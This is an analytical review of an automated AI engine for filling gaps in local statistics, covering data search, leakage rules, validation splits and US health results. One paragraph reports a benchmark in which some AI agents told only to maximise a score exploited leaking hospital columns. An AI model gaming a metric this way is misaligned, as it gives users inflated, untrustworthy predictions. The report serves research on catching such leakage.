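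The boundary between the top categories isn't clear either. Data Commons publishes its compilation under CC BY, which requires attribution, while the data in it come from many sources. A CC BY dataset could presumably score four points as openly licensed data from a repository or two as academic data requiring attribution.

How much relevant information the engine loses in practice depends on what it does with low-scoring datasets. If it keeps both the prices and the rainfall data, the model can still learn from the prices. Ma and colleagues give no cut-off score, so it's unclear when the engine drops a dataset. The redundancy score could make it more likely to drop the prices if it treats them as a duplicate of the higher-scoring rainfall data.

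### One table, passed by reference

In the sixth step, the engine merges the datasets it has kept into a single table, using the join key from the agency's survey. It converts map coordinates and dates to standard formats and records where each dataset came from. The table then goes to the next stage, which adds the embeddings.

The language model directs all this without reading the table, which can be too large for its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The United States has about 84,000 census tracts, the small areas used for local statistics. With 330 numbers from PDFM and 64 from AlphaEarth for each tract, the embeddings alone total over 33 million numbers. So the model receives a short label for the table, which Ma and colleagues call an opaque handle, and passes it to the software tools to specify which table to work on.

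Programmers call this passing by reference, as opposed to passing by copy. In a case study with large networks of linked data, *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) found that copying the data into the prompt was generally less accurate and failed when the network was too large for the context window.

A chemistry experiment shows how much text a reference can save. In *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents*, Labate, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to find molecules similar to a given one. The job required moving a grid of about 2.1 million numbers from one tool to another. With the grid written out as text, the job would have used about 20.8 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read. With a reference, it used about 1,234. On a smaller task that worked with or without references, using them cut tokens from 6,411 to 842 and time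 from 43 seconds to 11.

The disadvantage is that the model doesn't see the values unless a tool reports them. Some rainfall files use −999 to mark a missing reading. The column's name doesn't indicate this, and averaging those entries with real rainfall would produce nonsense, so the engine needs tools that check the range of each column.

### No separate test of the search

Ma and colleagues measure how well the finished models predict, but not how well the engine finds data. This is a common gap. *UrbanDS* (2026), which presents an agent system for urban data, points out that benchmarks for data-science agents generally supply the datasets.

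Some recent projects do test the search separately. *UrbanTrace* (2026) uses 28 urban research problems and 112 New York City datasets. Each problem describes a goal without naming the right data, and *UrbanTrace* runs each one five times because a language model's choices can vary. *OGD4All* (2026) has 430 datasets from Zurich and 199 questions, some of which the available data cannot answer. It measures how many of the relevant datasets an agent finds and how many of the datasets it finds are relevant. *GeoFitBench-LLM* (2026) comes closest to the engine's second step. In its 48 test cases, a model has to specify what data an analysis needs, including the dates and level of detail.

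A similar test of the engine could use past studies where experts had already agreed on the best available covariates. It would measure how often the engine missed them. A final R² can't measure this, because a model may score well when the embeddings make up for a poor search, or badly when no good data exist.

The ablations provide some indirect evidence. Adding covariates to the embeddings raised the average R² for the health indicators from 61.8% to 76.8%, but those covariates came from Data Commons, so the result is little evidence of how well the open-web search works. The engine searched more widely for the natural-hazard scores. The average improved, but R² fell on five of the 20 targets, and the published list of covariates for coastal flooding includes distance to geological fault lines. That entry may be in the wrong row, since several others also seem to belong to a different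 hazard.

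## How does it build and check a model?

By this stage the engine has one table, with a row for each district and columns for the district's covariates and embeddings. It still has to remove columns that would reveal the value it is meant to predict, prepare the remaining columns, choose a type of model and test it.

### Leakage

Suppose one of the columns is the number of food parcels delivered to each district. This column would be extremely useful for predicting hunger in the surveyed districts, because relief agencies send parcels where surveyors have found hunger. If the analysts hide five surveyed districts to test the model, the parcel counts reveal the answers and the model scores very well. But the agency wants predictions for districts that no surveyor has reached. Those districts have received no parcels, so the model predicts no hunger there, even if people are hungry.

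This is leakage, in which a model receives information about the answer that it would not have in real use, inflating its score. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than decades-old logistic regression models.

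Automation makes leakage more likely, because a program told only to maximise a score should use any leaking column that raises it. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build models that predict whether a hospital patient will die. Some of the columns, such as the length of the stay, contained information not known at admission. When told only to maximise the score, GPT-6-astra and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash used such columns in all ten of their runs. When also told to predict at admission, neither model used them in any of ten runs. A Claude Fable 5.1 run avoided them with or without that instruction, while an older DeepSeek model used them in nine of ten runs despite it. *SemPipes* (2026) also reports leakage in modelling code written by two automated systems, AIDE and CatDB, which tended to repeat mistakes from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions.

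So explicit rules seem to help current models a good deal, and the engine has four of them.

### The Feature Gate

Ma and colleagues call these rules the Feature Gate. A language model applies them to every candidate covariate, using the mathematical definition of the target in the user's request. One of the published requests on social vulnerability gives the whole formula, which ranks places by poverty, unemployment, income, education and health insurance. But the request about high cholesterol gives only the variable's name, so the language model would have to find out how the CDC calculates it.

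The gate rejects any variable that is part of the target's formula or a direct proxy for one of its parts. In Ma and colleagues' example, the target is a housing affordability index, equal to income divided by rent, and the gate excludes median rent. Otherwise a model could score well just by relearning the division. The right choice is less clear if a user has rents for every district but incomes for only half of them. Rent is then a good covariate, since it is available wherever the model has to make a prediction. Excluding it keeps the test score a fair measure of how much the model has discovered, but makes the map worse. The rule also conflicts with the data search, which looks for variables as close to the target as possible. Ma and colleagues don't say how close a proxy can be before the gate should reject it.

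A covariate also fails if it comes from the same survey as the target, or from the same imputation model (a statistical model that fills in missing values). For example, the gate would exclude census figures on age and income if the target were a climate vulnerability score calculated from the same census tables. Data from the same source share errors. If surveyors in one district interviewed mostly richer households, they would record too much income and too little hunger, and a model could use one mistake to predict the other. When the target concerns population, the gate also excludes counts, such as the number of housing units, but allows rates, such as median income.

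This rule is hard to apply when datasets' common origin isn't obvious. One ministry may publish a poverty map and another may publish hunger figures, both based on the same household survey, with no mention of it in either title. Bao and colleagues tested how much names matter by giving the leaking hospital columns harmless ones. A filter that looked for suspicious names caught the leak in all ten runs before the change and in none after it. A check that traced each column back to its source still caught it every time. The engine records where it got each dataset, but that may be the website that supplied the file rather than the survey that produced the numbers.

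The gate also excludes effects of the target. It allows covariates that are causes of the target, background conditions or things that share a cause with it. For example, Ma and colleagues say late deliveries should not be used to predict traffic congestion, because congestion makes deliveries late. The food parcels would fail for the same reason. Food prices are harder to classify, because high prices cause hunger, but families who run out of money buy less, which can push prices down. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that formally verifying the direction of cause is an open problem, especially when the influence runs both ways.

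Even when the direction of cause and effect is obvious, the rule can exclude good data. Clinic admissions for malnutrition are an effect of hunger. If clinics in every district report them, they are a sensible guide to hunger where there has been no survey, much as a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms. The aid agency needs information that will exist in the places and at the times it wants predictions for. Bao and colleagues check for something similar, whether each input is available at the moment of prediction. The engine is also inconsistent, because its rules cover named covariates but not embeddings, which can contain effects of the target too, as in the earlier example of searches about insulin.

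Fourth, a covariate must date from before or during the period being predicted. To predict hunger in March, the engine could use rainfall through March but not the full-year total. This rule can still admit information that arrived too late. If a laboratory confirmed on 10 June that somebody fell ill on 1 June, the case would pass the date check, yet nobody making a forecast on 2 June could have used it. Statistical offices also revise old figures, so a safer rule would go by the date each figure became public.

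Pasumarthi and Shetty describe the gate as strict, but its strictness depends on the language model's judgement. Ma and colleagues don't report how often the gate accepts a bad covariate or rejects a good one, and some of the covariates in the US tests appear to break the rules. The engine's structure does provide one protection, since the agent that trains the models cannot fetch or alter data and so cannot search for a leaking column to improve its score.

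### Preparing the columns

The engine drops columns with too many missing entries, though Ma and colleagues don't give the cut-off. It fills the remaining gaps with the column's mean, median or most common value, calculated from the training rows alone. Suppose maize costs 100 on average in the 45 training districts and 140 in the five hidden ones. The engine would fill gaps with 100, because using the average over all 50 districts, 104, would bring a little information about the hidden ones into training.

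Filling in a missing value with an average can still mislead. A price may be missing because fighting has closed the market, and the average makes that district look ordinary.

The measured covariates then go through four adjustments:

| Adjustment | When the engine applies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm, log(1 + x) | The values are very lopsided (skewness above 1 or below −1) | Densities of 10 and 10,000 people per square kilometre become 2.4 and 9.2 |
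| Clipping | A value lies outside the 1st to 99th percentile | Among 1,000 districts, the ten wettest get roughly the same rainfall figure |
| Removing near-duplicates | Two columns have a correlation above 0.95 or below −0.95 | The engine keeps the number of people or the number of households, but not both |
| Scaling | Always | With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, a price of 130 becomes 1.5 |

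These steps are standard, but some could do harm. Taking logarithms helps when a few values are far above the rest. When a few are far below the rest, it makes the column more lopsided, and it can't be done for values of −1 or less, such as winter temperatures in Celsius. Ma and colleagues mention no exception for either case. Clipping protects a model from typing errors, but it also changes extreme rainfall values, which may be the most informative ones in a study of floods. Removing near-duplicate columns barely affects accuracy, but it can affect the explanation, because the final report can credit only the column that was kept.

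For the embeddings, the engine skips these steps and only scales each list of numbers to a length of 1. When a list of 330 numbers has a length of 1, a typical number in it is about 0.055, while a typical scaled covariate is about 1. In a linear model, an embedding number therefore needs a weight about 18 times as large to have the same influence, and ridge regression penalises large weights. Unless the engine sets a separate penalty for the embeddings, which Ma and colleagues don't mention, its linear models may make too little use of them.

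### What training minimises

All three kinds of task follow the recipe given earlier, with Xᵢ as one long list that joins the covariates and the embeddings for place i. A common penalty is the squared error, which counts one miss of 10 points as heavily as four misses of 5. The tasks differ in what the engine adds up and where it then applies the trained model, whose settings are written θ*:

| Task | Training minimises | The trained model then predicts |
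|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps | Σ L(f(Xₒ; θ), yₒ) over surveyed places o | f(Xₘ; θ*) for each missing place m of the same type |
| Downscaling | Σ L(f(X_c; θ), y_c) over large areas c | f(X_z; θ*) for each small area z |
| Nowcasting | Σ L(f(Xᵢ,ₜ; θ), yᵢ,ₜ) over places i and past dates t | The rise in confirmed cases over the next seven days |

In nowcasting, the answer yᵢ,ₜ is Cᵢ(t + 7) − Cᵢ(t), where Cᵢ(t) is the total number of confirmed cases in place i on day t. If a health zone's total goes from 12 to 19 in a week, the answer is 7.

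In downscaling, averages for large areas hide extremes. A state with moderate rainfall overall may contain one very dry district, so the model may have to make predictions for conditions that were absent from its training data. The size of the resulting errors depends partly on the type of model.

### Linear models, trees and neural networks

The engine's linear models are ridge regression, described earlier, lasso and elastic net. Lasso penalises the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares, which sets many of them to exactly zero, dropping those inputs. Elastic net mixes the two penalties. A strong penalty makes linear models hard to overfit, but they can't capture that high prices matter only in districts far from a road, for example, unless someone adds that interaction as an input. They also extend every trend in a straight line, which can produce impossible predictions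 such as 110% of households.

Boosted trees build up a prediction through many small corrections. For example, if 50% of households in a district are short of food and the average over all districts is 30%, the model starts by predicting 30%, which is 20 points too low. It then builds a small decision tree, which groups districts by criteria such as whether maize costs more than 120. If this district lands in a group where predictions are 16 points too low on average, the model adds only a fraction of that, perhaps a quarter, which raises its prediction to 34%. Each later tree predicts the errors that remain, and there may be hundreds of trees.

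Trees can learn combinations of conditions. The logarithms and scaling described above don't affect them, because a threshold can separate the same districts either way. But a standard tree model can't extend a trend beyond its training data. If the driest training area has 400 millimetres of rain, the model will treat a district with 200 millimetres as though it had about 400. The engine uses two implementations of boosted trees, scikit-learn's histogram-based boosting and XGBoost.

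The last option is a multi-layer perceptron, a basic neural network. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple curve or cut-off and passes the result to the next layer. The network can represent very complicated relationships, but it usually needs many examples to distinguish real ones from chance patterns. Dropout helps prevent it from learning chance patterns by switching off random units during training, so that it can't rely too much on any of them.

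To choose between these models, the engine sets aside some of the training data as a validation set. It trains many versions with different settings, such as the depth of the trees or the strength of the penalty, and scores each on the validation set. It can try them one after another or in parallel. Hard limits on complexity keep the search from using too much computing power. The version with the best score then makes predictions for the test set.

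The winning version's validation score is usually too high, because luck helped it win. Suppose 50 versions all have a true score of 60%, and chance moves each validation score independently by about three points. The best validation score would then be about 67%. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) therefore recommends a separate test set when there are enough data. The test set only helps if it isn't used to choose the data or the model.

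The engine reports R² and four other measures, including the average error in the target's own units and the correlation between predictions and true values. A high correlation doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, because the correlation would still be a perfect 1 if every prediction were exactly 20 points too high.

### Which places to hide

Ma and colleagues list three ways to form the validation set. A random split sets aside a fifth of the training rows. A spatial group split sets aside whole regions. Three-fold cross-validation sets aside each third of the rows in turn, which gives a steadier score when data are scarce. They recommend random splits for quick trials and for independent rows, but don't explain how the engine chooses a method.

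Places are rarely independent. Neighbouring districts share weather, markets and roads, so they tend to resemble each other, which is called spatial autocorrelation. Here is an invented map of 20 districts, with the percentage of households short of food in each:

| | 1 (west) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (east) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (north) | 10 | 19 | 32 | 41 | 51 |
| B | 12 | 21 | 30 | 41 | 52 |
| C | 9 | 22 | 30 | 41 | 49 |
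| D (south) | 11 | 20 | 29 | 39 | 50 |

A crude rule could predict each hidden district from the average of the known districts that border it, ignoring diagonals. If a random split hides A3, B5, C2 and D4, the rule predicts 30, 47, 20 and 40, and misses by 2, 5, 2 and 1 points, or 2.5 on average. Its R² is 93%, although it uses no information about what causes hunger.

If we hide the whole eastern column instead, the only known neighbours are in column 4, so the rule predicts 41, 41, 41 and 39. It misses by 10, 11, 8 and 11, an average of 10 points. The map and the rule are the same as before, but the error is four times as large.

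A model can behave like this rule even without coordinates, because its covariates may reveal where a place is. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) showed this with a map of forest biomass in central Africa, in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. They combined data on 11.8 million trees into about 60,000 squares one kilometre across, then trained a random forest to predict biomass from satellite, climate and terrain data. With random cross-validation, R² was 53%. When they hid whole clusters of squares, it fell to 14%, and for squares more than 100 kilometres from any training data it was close to zero. A model that used only coordinates did about as well. The covariates could also place a square to within about 25 kilometres, so the original model had probably been using them largely to identify location.

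Embeddings could identify a location even more precisely. *CITYREP* (2026), a benchmark for embeddings of urban areas, compared random splits with splits that hold out whole blocks of a city. Random splits gave higher scores for most models and tasks. The difference was largest for densely sampled targets such as population, and smaller for coarse ones such as economic output.

### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

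Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that hiding whole regions can also give a badly wrong estimate of a model's error, which suggests that the engine should not always do it. They treated a biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, so that they could calculate any model's real error. They then drew samples of 500 squares, trained a model on each sample and compared several ways of estimating its error, repeating this 500 times for each sampling pattern.

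Ordinary random cross-validation gave almost the right answer when the samples were spread evenly or at random, but it was too optimistic when they were clustered. The spatial methods were too pessimistic in all cases. Most places on a well-sampled map have a training point nearby, so a test that removes every nearby point measures the error in a situation that seldom arises. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), whom Ma and colleagues cite in support of spatial splits, had also warned that hiding blocks can overstate a model's error by forcing it to extrapolate.

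Wadoux and colleagues would rather check a model by surveying a new random sample of places than by cross-validation. Autocorrelation is then not a problem, because a random sample represents the whole map, including the places close to training data. This is the best method when it is possible, but an aid agency that could survey a random sample of every district would have less need for a model.

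*Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) defends the spatial methods by arguing that judging a predictive model is different from judging one particular map. The distinction matters if somebody plans to use the model elsewhere. Wadoux and colleagues had already objected that nobody had properly defined this distinction, and that Ploton and colleagues were in fact measuring the accuracy of a map.

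The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since both sides accept that random cross-validation overestimates accuracy when the training data are clustered. Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon experiment with four sampling patterns and tried a compromise, measuring how far places on the map were from the nearest training point and then choosing validation sets at similar distances from the training data. This gave reliable estimates for random, uneven and clustered samples. It still overestimated accuracy when the model had to predict for an entirely separate region, because conditions there could differ from anything in the training data. They recommend restricting both the map and its accuracy score to places that resemble the training data.

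For the invented map, the right test depends on which districts the surveyors missed. If the gaps are scattered, the agency should expect errors of about 2.5 points. If fighting has closed off the whole east, it should expect about 10. The engine has the locations of both the surveyed and the unsurveyed districts, so it could measure the distances between them and choose a matching split, but Ma and colleagues describe no such step. Besides distorting the score, a random split can lead the engine to select a model that is good at recognising neighbourhoods over one that would work in a new region.

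### The overfitting guard

A model overfits when it learns patterns in its training data that don't hold elsewhere. Before training, the engine rates this risk as low, medium or high based on the number of rows, the number of inputs per row and whether the rows fall into geographic groups. At medium risk it limits the depth of the trees. At high risk it uses strong penalties and favours linear models.

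The number of rows in the Nigerian training data can make overfitting look less likely than it is. The data has 1,200 rows, covering 30 states over 40 months. PDFM and AlphaEarth together supply 394 embedding numbers for each state, about one for every three rows. But if each state's embeddings stay the same from month to month, the rows contain only 30 different sets of embeddings, and 394 is about 13 times that number.

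A model with far more weights than places can fit its training data perfectly and still predict badly elsewhere. A random split would not reveal this, because it would put about 32 months of each state's data in the training set and eight in the validation set. The model could then get a good score by matching each state's embedding to its usual level of hunger, without learning anything about how places with different embeddings compare.

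Medical researchers have the same problem when they have many recordings from a few patients. A model can learn to recognise each patient and remember the diagnosis. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, argue that the validation data should differ from the training data in the same way that future patients will. A model meant for new patients must therefore be tested on patients left out of its training. For the engine, this means leaving out whole states, as Ma and colleagues did when they cross-validated the Nigerian models. This reveals the problem but can't fix it, because the model still has at most 29 places to learn from. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, a commentary on the medical work, Little agrees that the problem is important but argues that leaving out whole patients does not fix it.

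The engine's risk check takes geographic groups into account, so it may identify the Nigerian data as high risk, but Ma and colleagues don't publish the thresholds.

After training, the engine checks for signs of failure, such as a negative R² on the validation set or a large gap between the training and validation scores (95% and 40%, for example). If it finds either, it discards the model and starts again with stronger penalties and more cautious settings. This check depends on how the data is split, because a model that merely recognises places will do well on a random validation set and never trigger a retry.

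The engine retries only once, to avoid an endless loop. The limit also reduces the chance of a model passing by luck. Ma and colleagues don't say what happens if the second model fails too, so a user would need to check the validation score before relying on the map.

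## How well does it predict health and social vulnerability in the United States?

In tests of filling gaps in US data, the engine improved most over its baseline on health indicators. Ma and colleagues had it predict 21 of them for about 84,000 census tracts. Each indicator is a percentage of adults, such as the share with diabetes, the share who smoke or the share who visited a dentist in the past year. The values come from PLACES, the CDC's set of local health estimates.

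The researchers hid a random fifth of the tracts, about 17,000, and used the other 67,000 for training. They then averaged the R² scores for the 21 indicators:

| Inputs | Builder | Mean R² | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDFM and AlphaEarth | Bell and colleagues, by hand | 60% | Not given |
| PDFM | The engine | 59.7% | 58.6% to 60.9% |
| PDFM and AlphaEarth | The engine | 61.8% | 60.6% to 62.9% |
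| PDFM, AlphaEarth and Data Commons covariates | The engine | 76.8% | 76.1% to 77.6% |

Going from 60% to 76.8% is a gain of 16.8 percentage points. Ma and colleagues give it as 23 points in one place, which is a mistake. (The relative gain is 28%, so that isn't where the 23 comes from either.)

Nearly all of the gain, 15 of the 16.8 points, came when the covariates were added. When the engine had the same two sets of embeddings as the hand-built models, its automatic search for a better model added at most 1.8 points.

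Ma and colleagues conclude that covariates and embeddings together beat either one alone on every benchmark, but for health they show only that the combination beats the embeddings. They don't report a score for the covariates alone, so the covariates might have scored 76% on their own.

### What the hand-built models left out

Ma and colleagues compare the engine with models from Bell and colleagues, who used the same fixed settings for every indicator and did no tuning. Ma and colleagues nevertheless describe these models as "manual expert pipelines" with hand-picked inputs and careful tuning. Bell and colleagues wanted to test whether PDFM and AlphaEarth complement each other, so they left out census data, which almost any health analyst would have tried early on. The comparison with the engine therefore mostly measures the effect of adding ordinary statistics to a model that had none.

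Bell and colleagues did publish a score for each indicator. These are some of their R² results:

| Indicator | AlphaEarth | PDFM | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual check-up | 62% | 68% | 71% |
| Dental visit | 53% | 63% | 69% |
| Obesity | 41% | 61% | 65% |
| Diabetes | 39% | 59% | 61% |
| High cholesterol | 41% | 53% | 56% |
| Binge drinking | 31% | 49% | 50% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 25% | 43% | 46% |

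The best and worst indicators are 25 points apart. Ma and colleagues give only the average for the engine, so readers can't tell whether the covariates helped as much with kidney disease as with dental visits. Results for each indicator would be useful because the CDC calculates all these figures in a way that makes some covariates much better at predicting them than they would be at predicting real disease.

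### How the CDC estimates disease in a census tract

PLACES gets its health data from the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a telephone survey. The survey has more than 400,000 respondents a year and is designed to give figures for whole states, according to *Linking Local-Level Chronic Disease and Social Vulnerability Measures to Inform Planning Efforts*. That is an average of about five people per census tract, and some tracts will have none. Local governments need local figures, so the CDC estimates them with a method called multilevel regression and poststratification.

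The regression works out how likely different kinds of people are to have a condition. Greenlund, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *PLACES*, describe its inputs. For a person with probability p of having diabetes, the model has roughly this form:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = age + sex + race or ethnicity + education + b × county poverty + state adjustment + county adjustment.

The CDC estimates each term on the right from the survey answers. There are 13 age groups, two sexes, eight racial or ethnic groups and four levels of education. County poverty is the percentage of adults below 150% of the federal poverty level, taken from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The two adjustments allow for states and counties where people are healthier or sicker than their make-up would suggest.

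Poststratification then applies these probabilities to the people who live in each place. The CDC divides the population into 208 groups, using 13 age groups, two sexes and eight categories of race or ethnicity. It takes each group's size from census counts for individual blocks. Those counts don't include education, so the CDC assigns education levels by random sampling. It multiplies each group's size by its probability, adds up the expected cases and divides by the number of adults. To get a margin of error, it repeats the calculation 1,000 times with slightly different versions of the regression.

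Suppose, to simplify, that only age matters, and that the regression gives a 5% chance of diabetes to adults under 50 in a certain county and a 20% chance to older ones. Two tracts in the county have 3,000 adults each:

| Tract | Under 50 | 50 and over | Expected cases | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,100 | 900 | 105 + 180 = 285 | 9.5% |
| B | 1,200 | 1,800 | 60 + 360 = 420 | 14.0% |

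The CDC can estimate both rates without surveying anyone in either tract. Within a county, the estimates differ only because the tracts have different mixes of people.

### What a high score means

Suppose somebody trains a model to predict these rates from one covariate, the share of adults who are 50 or over, which is 30% in tract A and 60% in tract B. The model learns that the rate is 5 + 15 × the share, and it predicts every tract in the county perfectly, with an R² of 100%. But it has only learned the CDC's calculation. If a good local clinic had reduced the true rate in tract B to 8%, the model would still predict 14%, and that would still count as correct in the test.

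Ma and colleagues don't list the covariates the engine used for the health indicators, but their general inventory of Data Commons inputs includes poverty rates, household income, and age and gender distributions. The CDC uses several of these directly in its calculation. The 76.8% therefore measures how closely the engine can reproduce the CDC's estimates when it has some of the same inputs. It doesn't measure how well the engine predicts disease.

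Some of the variation in PLACES comes from people's answers about their health, because the state and county adjustments reflect what survey respondents in those places said. A model that predicts differences between counties therefore has to capture something about health that the make-up of their populations doesn't explain. A single R² across all tracts mixes differences between counties with differences within them, so scoring the two separately would have helped.

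In *Using the Data*, the CDC asks researchers to be careful when interpreting any regression that combines PLACES with an area's demographic characteristics, because PLACES already incorporates age, sex, race or ethnicity, education and poverty. Greenlund and colleagues give the same warning. The CDC doesn't forbid such regressions, and the engine's test doesn't misuse the data. But a user who reads in the engine's report that poverty is a strong predictor of diabetes should know that the CDC used poverty data to produce the diabetes figures.

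The other limits of PLACES also apply to any model trained on it. The CDC describes its local figures as the "statistically expected prevalence" of a condition. It advises against using them to track changes in a small area over time, or to evaluate a local health programme, since the regression has no information about such programmes. It also says that some margins of error are very wide, especially in the smallest areas. The narrow interval around the engine's 76.8% leaves out those margins because it was calculated as if every CDC estimate were exact.

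The estimates are still reasonable as far as anyone has been able to check. The CDC reports strong or moderate correlations with direct survey results for states, counties and towns. There is much less evidence for smaller areas because, as *Comparison of Methods for Estimating Prevalence of Chronic Diseases and Health Behaviors* explains, surveys rarely have enough respondents there for a comparison. *Association Between Observed Climate Change and Cardiovascular Disease in the United States* notes that nobody has validated the tract estimates nationwide, though smaller studies found that similar estimates agreed well with electronic health records.

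### Should the Feature Gate have blocked the covariates?

The second of the engine's four leakage rules excludes covariates that share a survey or a statistical model with the target. PLACES closely resembles Ma and colleagues' example of a score calculated from census tables.

The census covariates could pass under a narrow reading of the rule. The rule refers to "the exact same underlying survey data", and the health answers come from a telephone survey that the covariates don't use. The published formula uses only one poverty figure per county from the American Community Survey, so banning the rest of that survey's data, such as tract-level household income, might seem excessive. An age distribution from that survey is also technically a different dataset from the block counts that the CDC uses.

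Even under this reading, the first rule excludes anything used to calculate the target, and close substitutes for it. Together, the two rules should have removed at least age, sex, race or ethnicity, education and poverty. If the gate did remove them, Ma and colleagues could greatly strengthen their result by publishing the list of remaining covariates. If it didn't, the gate failed, perhaps because the published request includes the target's name but not the CDC's formula.

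The inventory of Data Commons inputs also includes "chronic disease rates", which is more worrying. Data Commons holds the PLACES figures themselves, and the CDC calculates all of a tract's figures from the same population counts. A model given 20 of the indicators could probably predict the remaining one almost perfectly. The engine averaged 76.8%, so it probably had few or none of them.

Retraining the models without the CDC's inputs would show how much of the 15 points depends on them. An even better test would use outcomes that were counted directly. Muslim and colleagues came close in their study of heart-disease deaths, where adding ten census measures to a decision-tree model reduced its errors about as much as adding PDFM. In the PLACES test, adding covariates to the embeddings explained 39% of the variation that the embeddings alone had left unexplained. The two studies differ too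 much to compare directly, but the contrast is what one would expect if PLACES gives census data an artificial advantage.

### Matching embeddings to tracts

The covariates may also have had the fairer advantage of describing smaller areas. Ma and colleagues list no PDFM embeddings for census tracts and don't explain how the engine obtained them.

Bell and colleagues faced the same problem and converted embeddings from postal codes. If 70% of a tract's land lay in one postal code and 30% in another, they took 70% of the first embedding and 30% of the second. This is simple, but it counts land instead of people. If nearly everybody in the tract lives in the smaller part, the result mostly describes the wrong postal code. (AlphaEarth doesn't have this problem, because its squares are small enough to fit inside a tract. Bell and colleagues kept more detail than a plain average would, by recording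 how each of the 64 numbers was distributed across the tract.)

There are about five census tracts for every two postal-code areas. If the engine used a similar conversion, all the tracts in one postal code received identical PDFM embeddings, so PDFM could not distinguish a rich tract from a poor one among them. Census covariates can distinguish them because they are available for each tract.

Earlier results suggest that this matters. PDFM had an average R² of 73% when Agarwal and colleagues predicted the same 21 indicators for postal codes, but 56% when Bell and colleagues predicted them for tracts. Both teams held out a fifth of counties for testing. They used somewhat different models, and rates in smaller areas are usually harder to predict, but some of the 17-point drop probably comes from using one embedding for several tracts. Some of the engine's gain from covariates may therefore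 come from their finer resolution, and PDFM embeddings made for tracts might reduce that gain.

### What the random split implies

Bell and colleagues hid all the tracts in a fifth of counties. Ma and colleagues split the tracts at random, which is an easier test and doesn't match the earlier work's settings, although they say it does. The average US county has about 27 tracts, so under a random split, a hidden tract in such a county shares it with about 21 training tracts.

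Those neighbours are particularly informative in PLACES because the CDC's regression uses the same poverty figure and the same county adjustment for every tract in a county. A model that can infer a tract's location from its embedding or covariates can learn the effect of these shared terms from the training tracts and apply it to the hidden ones. When a whole county is hidden, the model has to predict that effect from other information. A random split can also put tracts with identical PDFM embeddings in both the training and test sets.

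The split seems to have had a modest effect on the embedding models' scores. PDFM scored 59.7% in the engine's test and 56% in the harder one, and the two sets of embeddings together scored 61.8% and 60%. Because the engine also searched for better models, the split can't easily account for more than a few points unless something else lowered the engine's scores. But a few points are enough to make the engine's 1.8-point advantage over the hand-built models meaningless as evidence for automatic model search.

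The 15-point gain from the covariates is more reliable, since the engine's own models were presumably all tested on the same data split. Nobody has reported how well the engine performs with the full set of inputs when whole counties are hidden.

### The case for the result

The objections about circularity matter much less if the aim is to fill gaps in PLACES itself. The engine then needs to reproduce the number the CDC would have published, and census data are available for the whole country, so using them is sensible even if it breaks the engine's own rules. An R² of 76.8% is good evidence that the engine could fill in scattered missing tracts.

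The 2025 release of PLACES lacks some estimates for entire states, according to *CDC*, a guide to the dataset by the data company PolicyMap. Kentucky and Pennsylvania collected survey data in too few months of 2023, so the release has no estimates for either state on any measure that depends on that year's survey. A separate set of seven measures on health-related social needs covers only 39 states and the District of Columbia.

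To fill these gaps, a model has to predict for entire states, so the right test would hide entire states. That test is considerably harder. When Agarwal and colleagues hid states instead of counties, PDFM's average for the health indicators fell from 73% to 58%. The CDC's formula would also be a strong alternative to the engine. It needs only census data and the state and county adjustments, so an analyst could apply it to Kentucky with the adjustments set to the national average. The engine would be worth using if it predicted better than that, and it might, because its embeddings could capture ways in which Kentucky isn't average.

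Filling such gaps is useful in practice. According to Greenlund and colleagues, researchers used PLACES to estimate how many people with chronic lung disease lived within 50, 100 and 200 miles of the path of Hurricane Florence in 2018, and could quickly update the number as the forecast path changed. The CDC has also used county obesity estimates made with the PLACES method to decide which places could apply for one of its programmes.

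The test also shows that the engine can handle a large job. It took a request of a few lines, found relevant statistics, matched them to tens of thousands of tracts and trained models that used them well. An analyst would have known to try census data, but would still have had to do that work.

### Social vulnerability in US counties

The Social Vulnerability Index is a CDC measure of how badly a disaster or disease outbreak is likely to affect a community because of who lives there and how they live. It has four themes: socioeconomic status, household characteristics, racial and ethnic minority status, and housing and transport. Each theme has a score, and a fifth score combines them. All the data come from the American Community Survey, according to *Social and Behavioral Factors Associated With Diabetes in Southern California*.

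The scores are rankings. For each ingredient of a theme, the CDC sorts all N counties and calculates

percentile rank = (rank − 1) ÷ (N − 1),

which gives 0 to the least vulnerable county and 1 to the most vulnerable. The socioeconomic theme has five ingredients: poverty, unemployment, income per person, the share of adults without a high-school diploma and the share of people without health insurance. The CDC adds up a county's five percentile ranks and then ranks the totals in the same way. In a country with only five counties, one with the second-highest poverty would get 0.75 for that ingredient. If its other four were 0.5, 1, 0.75 and 0.5, its total would be 3.5, and its final score would depend on how many of the other counties had lower totals.

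Ma and colleagues put this whole formula in a request, which lets the Feature Gate identify and reject all five ingredients, so the engine has to predict vulnerability from other data. Without the gate, the engine could download the ingredients and calculate the score exactly. The request with the full formula belongs to a test that predicts vulnerability in postal-code areas from county data. The published request for the county test describes the score only as depending on indicators like poverty, unemployment, income and education, and leaves out health insurance.

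The engine trained on about 2,400 counties and predicted about 600 others. These are the average R² scores for the five parts of the index:

| Inputs | Mean R² | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Covariates | 50.2% | 44.2% to 55.6% |
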